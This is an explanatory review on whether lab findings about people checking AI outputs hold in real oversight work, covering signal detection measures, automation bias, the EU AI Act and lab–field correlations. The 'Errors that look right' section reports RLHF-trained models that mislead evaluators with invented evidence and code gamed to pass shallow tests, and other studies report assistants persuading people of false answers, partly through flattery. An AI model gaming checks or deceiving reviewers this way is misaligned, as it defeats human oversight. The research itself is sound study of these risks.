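# How far lab studies of human verification of AI generalize to deployed oversight

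## What does it mean for a finding about human checking to generalize?

Human verification of AI means a person judges whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable before anyone uses it. Hospitals, software companies, courts and online platforms depend on it in some form. Most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments in which the checkers were students, volunteer experts or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). Less evidence comes from people who check AI outputs as part of their jobs. How far the experimental findings hold for those jobs varies from finding to finding and is still partly unknown.

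Two people are doing roughly the same task, checking AI output for errors. One is a paid participant in an online experiment who has to judge 20 AI answers to factual questions, ten of which are wrong. The participant knows from the instructions that the AI makes mistakes and has nothing else to do for half an hour, and the verdicts will have no consequences. The other is a physician in the late afternoon, about to sign the thirtieth AI-drafted visit note of the day. The earlier drafts were mostly fine. The physician was in the room for the visit and so knows things that may be missing from the draft. The next patient is waiting, and if the physician misses a wrong dose, it will go into the patient's record under the physician's signature.

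Both of them are reviewers, which means anyone who does the verifying, whatever their job title. But the participant is in a lab study, an experiment in which people know that their verdicts have no real consequence. A radiologist who rereads old scans for a research team is in a lab study even at her usual desk. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* is a typical example. It reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. Changing what participants learned beforehand affected how well they found the errors, and so did changing how the screen presented the information. Field evidence is data from verification that people do as part of real work, such as the physician's edits to those thirty notes.

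Almost all the field evidence concerns honest mistakes, which the system isn't trying to get past the reviewer. A deceptive system could place errors where reviewers look least, so the miss rate for honest mistakes doesn't put an upper limit on the miss rate for deliberate errors.

### Scoring a reviewer

An output is either faulty or correct, and the reviewer either flags it or lets it pass. That gives four cases.

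| | Output is faulty | Output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | Hit | False alarm |
| Reviewer passes it | Miss (an escaped error) | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. The base rate is the share of all outputs under review that contain an error. It is 50 percent for the participant above and probably far lower for the physician.

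A miss rate alone says little about skill, since a person who flags everything never misses. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, deals with this by splitting performance into two parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them as how well the evidence separates two states of the world and how cautiously the person sets the bar for responding. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The standard guide to the calculations is by Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The two measures are discriminability, d′, and the criterion, c:

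d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1, 16 percent about −1 and 2 percent about −2. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty outputs from correct ones. A positive c means the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before flagging anything.

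Suppose Ana and Ben each check 100 faulty and 100 correct outputs. Ana flags 84 of the faulty ones and 16 of the correct ones, so her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and her c is 0. Ben flags 50 of the faulty ones and 2 of the correct ones, so his d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2 and his c is 1. Ben tells faulty outputs from correct ones about as well as Ana does, but he misses about three times as many errors because he needs more convincing before he flags an output. Training him to recognise errors would not address the reason he misses them.

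Suppose Ana and Ben each check 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty, and their rates stay the same. This is a large assumption, since rarity may itself change how people check. Ana misses about 3 errors and wrongly flags about 157 correct outputs, while Ben misses 10 errors and wrongly flags about 20 correct outputs. Ben is now more accurate, at 97 percent to Ana's 84, whereas Ana was more accurate when half the outputs were faulty, at 84 percent to Ben's 74. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the base rate is reported with it.

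Theory also gives a best place to put the criterion. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) lays out how it follows from the probability of a signal, the detector's sensitivity and the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the simplest form, with p for the base rate,

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where β* is how many times likelier the evidence should be under a faulty output than under a correct one before the reviewer flags it. (Dividing the natural logarithm of β* by d′ gives the matching value of c.) At a base rate of 2 percent and equal costs, β* is 49. If a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, β* falls back to 1. So the right amount of suspicion depends on how common errors are and on what they cost, and both of these usually change between an experiment and a job.

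If a reviewer flags no correct outputs, the false alarm rate is zero and z is infinite, a problem that matters more in the field than in the lab. Researchers handle this with a small adjustment to the counts, such as the log-linear correction in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a perception study. The adjustment makes the formula usable but adds no information, so a month of real work that contains four known errors still provides very little information about any reviewer's d′.

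### Automation bias and justified reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even when available evidence contradicts it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites an older definition from psychology, in which people use the machine's answer "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Relying on a system that is usually right is often the correct thing to do, so a person who accepts a wrong output is not necessarily showing automation bias.

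*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) considers a person working alongside an automated detector. An ideal person would use two thresholds for deciding that a signal is present, a lower one when the detector has raised an alarm and a higher one when it has not. The detector's output is evidence, and it deserves more weight when the detector is better. A reviewer who gives a good system the benefit of the doubt will therefore let an occasional error through, as even an ideal reviewer would.

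Whether accepting a wrong output counts as automation bias depends on whether the reviewer had evidence against it or could have got it with reasonable effort. If a patient tells a physician "five milligrams" and the physician signs an AI draft that has fifty, the physician has failed to use evidence they already had. If only a pharmacy record that the physician can't open would reveal the mistake, signing the draft isn't bias. It's harder to judge a case where the record is two clicks away, because whether it's reasonable to skip the check depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how much harm an error does. Researchers who call this automation bias have made a judgement about that, whether or not they state it.

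For the same reason, the override rate (the share of AI outputs that people change or reject) is weak evidence by itself. If a system errs 3 percent of the time, a careful reviewer who catches every error and a bored one who rejects every thirty-third output will both have an override rate of about 3 percent. Telling them apart requires checking their decisions against the correct answers. Sterz and colleagues also describe reviewers who make the opposite mistake of overriding accurate outputs, because they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

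### Where lab and field differ

Methodologists discuss the move from study to workplace under the name of external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes it as the question of whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, and its list of threats includes convenience samples and short artificial tasks. For verification, the differences that matter most are these:

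- The people in experiments are often crowdworkers or students, while reviewers at work usually have training in the subject.
- The task in an experiment tends to be short and to have a known right answer, whereas a visit note or a change to a program can be long and its quality a matter of opinion.
- The base rate of errors is usually much higher in experiments, because an experimenter who has people for an hour needs enough errors to count.
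- The stakes for a participant are at most a small bonus, and for a working reviewer they can include a patient, a lawsuit or a job.
- Time for checking is whatever the experimenter allows, while at work it comes out of the time for everything else.
- Repetition in an experiment ends after some dozens of items, but a job can bring thousands over several years, with habits to match.
- Access to other information is narrow for participants, who mostly see what is on the screen, while a physician can open the chart, ask a colleague or remember the visit.
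- Freedom to ignore the AI also varies, since participants normally have to give a verdict on every output and a worker may be able to close the tool and do the task by hand.

Of these differences, training and access to the chart should make the physician better at checking than the participant, while haste and the thirtieth repetition should make the physician worse, so no single correction applies to all lab results. Comparing students in an experiment with physicians in a clinic also changes all eight differences at once. If the physicians miss more errors, the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. Experimenters can bring some of the differences into the lab one at a time, for example by making errors rare or setting a time limit. They can't add real consequences, because the experiment would then no longer be a lab study.

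Some of the eight concern the reviewer's skill, and others concern whether the reviewer uses it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a search for cues and says that deficits of attention, motivation and training can impair it. An hour-long experiment may reveal a lack of training quite well, but it is poorly suited to detecting the inattention that sets in after a year of reviewing drafts that were nearly always fine.

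### Level, direction and mechanism

Asking whether a finding generalizes can mean several things, and people who disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions. For example, a hypothetical study might find that participants miss 40 percent of an AI system's errors, but only 25 percent when software highlights the doubtful passages.

The level transfers if reviewers at work also miss about 40 percent without highlights and 25 percent with them. The direction transfers if highlights reduce misses at work by any amount. The mechanism transfers if the causal explanation also holds at work, for example that people read highlighted passages closely and skim the rest.

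A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. If physicians in some hospital miss 70 percent of errors without highlights and 60 percent with them, the direction has transferred but the level has not. The mechanism can also transfer while the direction reverses. Suppose the experimenters placed the highlights by hand, so that they nearly always fell on real errors, but the hospital's software often marks the wrong lines. The physicians, like the participants, read the highlighted lines closely and skim the others. Because more of the errors are now in the lines they skim, they miss more than they would with no highlights. A hospital that added highlights because of the study's headline result would therefore make its checking worse.

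An effect can also have the same direction in the lab and at work but a different cause. Time pressure might raise the miss rate in an experiment because participants skim the text, and raise it at work because people stop opening the source record. Shorter outputs would then help the participants but do little for the workers.

Level is the least likely of the three to generalize, and the formula for β* gives one reason. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2, who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, misses 16 percent of errors when the base rate of faulty outputs is 50 percent and about 83 percent when it is 2 percent. The reviewer's skill and rule for setting the criterion are the same in both cases. Real reviewers are not ideal, so these figures don't predict their miss rates. But a miss rate from a lab study depends on both the reviewer and the base rate, so we should not expect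 it to carry over unchanged.

Which part of a finding needs to generalize depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know how many errors end up in its records needs the level. Someone choosing between two screen designs needs only the direction. Someone reasoning about a setting that nobody has yet measured can rely only on the mechanism.

### What rests on the answer

Much law and policy assumes that human review works. Sterz and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls for limits on fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion. Companies make the same assumption when they require a clinician to sign an AI-drafted note or a developer to approve a code change written by AI. Regulators increasingly want the review to have an effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective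 only if human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Whether human involvement usually has that impact is disputed. Sterz and colleagues call the research results mixed, and report both criticism that oversight can legitimize flawed systems and cases in which operators caught the machine's errors.

The most prominent legal example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before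 anyone acts on it, with exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to this wording. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

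Article 14 specifies no miss rate or test of effectiveness. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still have only forty seconds per case. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly objects that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Technical standards might fill in some of the detail, but only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

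The missing standards are one reason why Article 14 does not yet apply. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cite them along with delays in setting up national supervision. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces the official text with these dates. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

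## What do lab studies find when people check AI outputs?

Most experiments on how well people check AI outputs follow one plan.

### The standard experiment

Researchers choose tasks whose right answers they know. They recruit people, usually online, and show them each task with an AI system's answer. Some participants get a more accurate system than others, an explanation with the answer, or no AI at all. The researchers record whether each person accepts the AI's answer, then score these decisions against the known answers, separating cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

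In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how well people judge claims with different kinds of help. They drew 200 claims, half true and half false, from a collection that crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia to fool other people. Each of 80 paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, judged 20 claims. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. A third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), which gave a verdict and reasons, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, much like a one-round debate. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims.

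On average the explanations helped. People who saw only the claims got 59 percent right, compared with 74 percent for those who had an explanation and 73 percent for those who had the paragraphs. People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. The explanations look less helpful when the results are split by whether ChatGPT was right. The last two columns of the table below count disagreement with ChatGPT's verdict as a flag, even for the groups that never saw the verdict.

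| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |

People who read a single explanation missed 65 percent of ChatGPT's errors, while those who read explanations for both sides missed 44 percent. Their false alarm rate was higher, though, at 27 percent instead of 13, and d′ was almost the same. People who read both sides were more willing to disagree with ChatGPT but no better at knowing when to. Each group had 16 people, and the single-explanation group saw only about 70 wrong verdicts in total, so the smaller differences in d′ could easily be due to chance.

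The 65 percent also needs care. Of the people who saw only the claims, 51 percent were wrong on the same items, so most of those who accepted a bad explanation might have been wrong without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a way to separate the two. Where participants answer first and see the AI's answer afterwards, one can simply count how often they switch after a disagreement. Where they see the AI's answer from the start, a control group has to stand in for their first opinion:

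acceptance = (agreement with the AI among those who saw it − agreement among those who did not) / (disagreement among those who did not)

Applying this roughly to the group averages in the table gives (65 − 51) / 49, or 29 percent, for wrong explanations and (87 − 61) / 39, or 67 percent, for right ones. So wrong explanations misled about three in ten of the people who would otherwise have judged correctly. The 29 percent measures how much the AI misled people, but the 65 percent is still the figure to use for how many errors escape.

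*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) covers 22 peer-reviewed studies, published up to 2025, that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The studies had 309 participants on average, though the number varied widely. The participants were laypeople or crowdworkers in 20 of the 22 studies. About 45 percent of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and about a third simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Most tasks had two possible answers and took place in a single session. Few dealt with the open-ended text and code that people now spend much of their time checking.

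In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may make errors easier to catch than they are at work. A physician who opens an AI-drafted note has not first written their own, so they have no earlier version to compare it with.

### How many wrong answers people accept

ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023, so it matters whether people still accept wrong answers at such rates from newer systems. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, the last with GPT-5. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard, and students in a pilot got only 47 percent right. Each participant then discussed five questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes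 each, and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

The results depended on feedback. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent. When they didn't, the figures were 38 percent and 48 percent, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Without feedback, then, there was no reliable evidence that five conversations had taught people to distrust an assistant that was never right. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance started high and fell only once people saw evidence of errors. In the last experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent.

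The assistant in these experiments was instructed to argue for false answers, whereas one that had made an honest mistake might concede when a user objects. The lesson about feedback depends less on this difference, because it concerns what people can learn from their own verdicts. That lesson probably matters a good deal at work, where reviewers may not hear about a missed error until months later, if at all.

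AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people, over five experiments, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent of the time. In a later experiment, among participants with no money at stake, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The drop in "I don't know" answers was just as large when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested.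 Small payments for accuracy only partly reduced the harm.

This is strong evidence that seeing a plausible answer changes how people judge their own knowledge. It is poor evidence of how often a working reviewer errs, since nobody keeps using a tool that is wrong nearly every time. Marcoccia and colleagues say they designed the questions to isolate the effect, not to estimate the accuracy of AI assistants. They also found that three leading models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the film questions correctly. As models improve, researchers who want many errors on questions with known answers increasingly have to instruct the model to be wrong or search for unusual cases where it still fails. The errors in recent experiments may therefore resemble those in real work less than the errors in 2023 experiments did.

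All these designs require participants to give a verdict, but people who are free to skip the check often do. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier work in which people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where the answers were often wrong. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for literature reviews said they would trust its summaries without further checking. The tool required a person to approve its output at certain points. The survey recorded intentions, not behaviour, but a reviewer who acted on those intentions would approve the summaries without checking them.

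### Errors that look right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, can make a model's wrong outputs harder to catch. In RLHF, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs they rate highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training encourages both kinds of answer.

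In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For questions about long texts, they hired 35 people on Upwork, a freelancing site, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was right and could consult the text while deciding. The texts were about 3,700 words long, far more than most people can read in that time. For programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

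After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their outputs, although the models were hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, and measured the share of these wrong answers that evaluators approved, which the paper calls the false positive rate. On the reading questions, this rate rose from 41 to 65 percent with one kind of training signal and from 47 to 70 percent with another. On the programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent. With the first kind of signal, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of all the answers they saw, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

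Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the change. Before training, the model's wrong answers often came with arguments that contradicted themselves halfway through, but after training the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, had fewer of the slips that evaluators usually looked for, and passed the three to five tests that evaluators tended to write. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27 percent of the full set of tests for the problem. The untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

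The models were small even for 2024, and the training for programming used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because their evaluators checked programs in roughly this way. It is not very surprising that the model learned to pass those tests. But companies also train models on quick human judgments and limited test suites, and the result is a reason to expect that the errors left after such training will be the ones that quick checks miss. When they trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

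Newer evidence fits part of this account. Jones and colleagues found that their AI advisers persuaded people of false answers about as well as true ones, unless the person had started out very confident. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Conversation persuaded people much more than a one-line hint that gave the same answer. These experiments don't establish that training has made current models more misleading, because none of them compared a model before and after training.

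### What explanations do

An AI's explanations often persuade reviewers to accept its answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. *Is That Clear?* (2026), summing up earlier research, reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice without improving how well the person and the AI perform together. It also cites a finding that source links helped people reject wrong answers. This fits the table above, where people with Wikipedia paragraphs caught more of ChatGPT's errors than people with its explanation.

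Citing sources does not reliably stop people from accepting wrong answers either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34 percent of the time if no cited source seemed to support it, and 77 percent of the time if at least one did. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept their own answer 92 percent of the time if no source seemed to support the model's answer, and 35 percent of the time if at least one did. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. Even so, a citation that seems to support a wrong answer could do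 more harm than no citation.

The two results are compatible if the effect of a source depends on whether the reviewer uses it to test the answer. The people who had only Wikipedia paragraphs had to work out a verdict from them. A physician who already has the model's verdict may check only whether the citation fits that verdict.

Explanations sometimes have little effect. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested an AI warning tool on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. Everyone saw vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw a predicted chance of an emergency, annotations pointing to the relevant data, both or neither.

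AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' own account, reports how AI changed how well participants' scores separated patients heading for an emergency from the rest. Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100 percent means the scores no longer separated the two groups, and a larger fall means participants were more worried about the patients who were not heading for an emergency. When a prediction was on the screen, the annotations made no significant difference, even if the annotated data did not support the prediction.

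The algorithm's predictions did the most damage on cases where it was weak but participants did well easily by themselves. The results without AI show that participants had the evidence and could read it, so this is closer to automation bias in the strict sense than a crowdworker's wrong guess about an obscure claim is. But the evidence is mainly about students, because 12 licensed nurses are too few to support a separate conclusion.

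Full professional training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting those suggestions. The review also describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. If the recruiting result holds generally, improving an AI system reduces the number of errors it makes but also the share of them that reviewers catch.

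### People and AI together, compared with either alone

In experiments, a person checking an AI system's work does worse, on average, than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

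People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. They suggest this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

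The later experiments in this set, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall loss or gain when taken by themselves, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. But the loss came back when the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure depends on only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Results varied very widely between experiments in both analyses, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

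It would be a mistake to conclude that reviewers catch nothing. Take a task with two possible answers, in which rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one. A reviewer then makes the result more accurate only if

hit rate / false alarm rate > (1 − p) / p

where p is again the base rate. With the hotel reviews, where the AI was wrong 27 percent of the time, the reviewer's hit rate has to be at least 2.7 times the false alarm rate. At a base rate of 2 percent it has to be more than 49 times as high. Ben, the cautious reviewer from the earlier example, manages 25 times, so he would turn a system that is 98 percent accurate into a slightly less accurate combination, while stopping half the errors. If an escaped error does far more harm than a false alarm, he is well worth having, but an experiment that scores plain accuracy counts him as a loss. At work, moreover, a flag often leads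 to a second look and not to an automatic reversal, so a false alarm may cost only time.

In their pooled results from 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it came with an explanation. The 2026 result would follow if explanations lead people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether or not they are right, and the AI is usually more accurate than the person. Accepting more answers would then improve average performance, so a higher average doesn't show that explanations help people find errors.

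### Who takes part, and with what help

Online studies make it easy to recruit hundreds of people, but researchers can't see what participants are doing, and some hardly read the questions. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues excluded 17 of 140 students, including 14 who failed very easy attention checks and two who answered too fast. Such exclusions are good practice if the aim is to learn how people respond to advice they have read. But they also remove the least careful reviewers from the miss rate, whereas an employer's error figures include everyone who clicks "approve".

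Participants can also give the task to a chatbot in another window. In a group that is supposed to work without AI, this raises accuracy and makes the effect of the AI look smaller than it is. In a group that is checking an AI's answers, the study then measures the miss rate of a person with a second AI system. That rate will be too low if the second system is good and too high if both systems make the same mistake. Attention checks offer little protection because a chatbot can pass them. For one check, Jones and colleagues asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a question that older chatbots were known for getting wrong and current ones get right. They told participants not to use outside sources and excluded the one person who admitted doing so. The true number may be higher, since people have little reason to admit breaking a rule.

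Scores in the film experiments are indirect evidence that use of outside chatbots was not widespread. Participants without the study's AI answered only about 30 percent of the questions correctly, and those with it far fewer. Leading models could often answer these questions, so widespread use of outside chatbots would have raised both figures. Outside chatbot use is a greater risk in other tasks, especially those that involve writing or long texts, where a chatbot saves the most effort.

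Crowdworkers may also benefit less from AI than other people. They did in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. The difference in the 2026 analysis might arise because crowdworkers put in less effort, or because those in the comparison groups were already using AI. The analysis can't separate these explanations.

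The choice of material probably matters as much as the choice of people. Researchers picked claims written to deceive, questions that most students get wrong and film details that hardly anyone remembers, because easy items would have produced too few errors to study. People who know little about a subject have trouble rejecting a wrong answer that is stated confidently. The miss rates from these experiments are therefore likely to be too high for a reviewer who knows the subject and has time to look things up, but they may be about right for one with neither the knowledge nor the time.

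### The findings to compare with real work

1. Reviewers accept many wrong outputs, with miss rates between roughly 30 and 70 percent where researchers measured them directly.
2. Wrong outputs escape more often when they are fluent, consistent and free of the slips that reviewers look for.
3. Explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong outputs alike, and source material helps mainly when reviewers use it to test the answer.
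4. Reviewers who get no feedback on their verdicts do not learn how far to trust a system.
5. An AI answer on the screen makes people more confident and less willing to say that they don't know, even when it is wrong.
6. Training and experience in the subject reduce misses but do not eliminate them.
7. Reviewers check a more accurate system less carefully.
8. People with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two.

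## Do the same experts perform alike in the lab and at work?

These eight findings come mostly from laypeople in short experiments. The most direct way to learn whether such results hold at work is to study the same thing there and in the lab. Psychologists have long done this for topics such as leadership and aggression. A few medical researchers have gone further and given the same experts the same cases in a study and in the clinic.

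### What psychology as a whole suggests

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared lab and field results from 21 meta-analyses, each of which pooled many studies of one topic. This gave them 38 pairs of average effect sizes, with each pair measuring the same effect in the lab and in the field. For example, the effect for social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, was 0.47 standard deviations in the lab and 0.25 in the field. Across all 38 pairs the correlation was 0.73, so effects that were large in the lab tended to be large in the field too.

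In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), Gregory Mitchell repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. He found nearly the same overall correlation, 0.71, after leaving out one extreme pair (0.64 with it). He also counted how often an effect reversed, running one way in the lab and the other way in the field.

| Lab effects | Lab–field correlation | Share that reversed |
|---|---|---|
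| All | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial–organizational psychology | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small effects (r up to 0.20) | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium effects (r from 0.20 to 0.40) | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large effects (r above 0.40) | 0.83 | 3% |

Industrial–organizational psychology studies people at work, and checking AI outputs is work, so the field's high correlation is encouraging. Without this field, the overall correlation falls to 0.55. But the correlation also varies within the field. It was 0.97 for organizational behaviour and 0.74 for personnel evaluation and job performance, which is arguably closer to verification because it includes people judging other people's work.

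The size of an effect may be a better guide than its subject to whether it holds at work. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The advantage is a medium effect when converted to Mitchell's scale (r of about 0.30), and the shortfall is a small one (about −0.11). If verification resembles the topics in Mitchell's data, the shortfall is more likely than the advantage to reverse at work.

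Lab and field results can be highly correlated and still differ greatly. Suppose three changes to a reviewer's screen reduce the miss rate by 5, 10 and 20 percentage points in the lab. At work, the first raises it by 5 points, the second does nothing and the third reduces it by 10. The correlation between the two sets of results is 1, because every result is 10 points worse at work, but only the third change is worth making. In Mitchell's data, the lab and field effects both averaged 0.17, but the differences between them had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the typical gap was about as large as the typical effect.

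These figures don't measure absolute error rates, because an effect size only compares two conditions. Mitchell's counts of reversals are evidence about whether an effect's direction transfers from the lab to the field, and the correlations are evidence about which effects will be relatively large.

The topics are also a favourable selection, because meta-analyses exist only for topics that many researchers thought worth pursuing. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) found a rank correlation of 0.73 between lab and field results in parallel social science experiments, but warned that researchers choose such pairs ad hoc and report them selectively. Mitchell advised against general verdicts, telling the Association for Psychological Science in *Great Results in the Psych Lab* that external validity is something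 "you have to take finding by finding, setting by setting".

### The case for keeping the lab

Lab results need checking in the field, but the economist John List, who has run field experiments since the 1990s, thinks it is a mistake to skip the lab altogether. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) argues that lab and field experiments measure different things, and that each is strong where the other is weak. Some other economists now regard the lab as a relic and want every serious question taken straight to the field. The share of lab experiments in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, has more than halved since 2000.

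List writes the difference between the effect of some treatment in the lab and its effect in the field as a sum:

lab effect − field effect = Δ(subjects) + Δ(environment) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(participation)

The field effect here is the average effect among people in their ordinary setting who don't know they are being studied. The four terms on the right arise because a lab experiment typically uses students or other convenient subjects, puts them in an artificial environment, tells them they are in a study, and includes only those who agree to take part.

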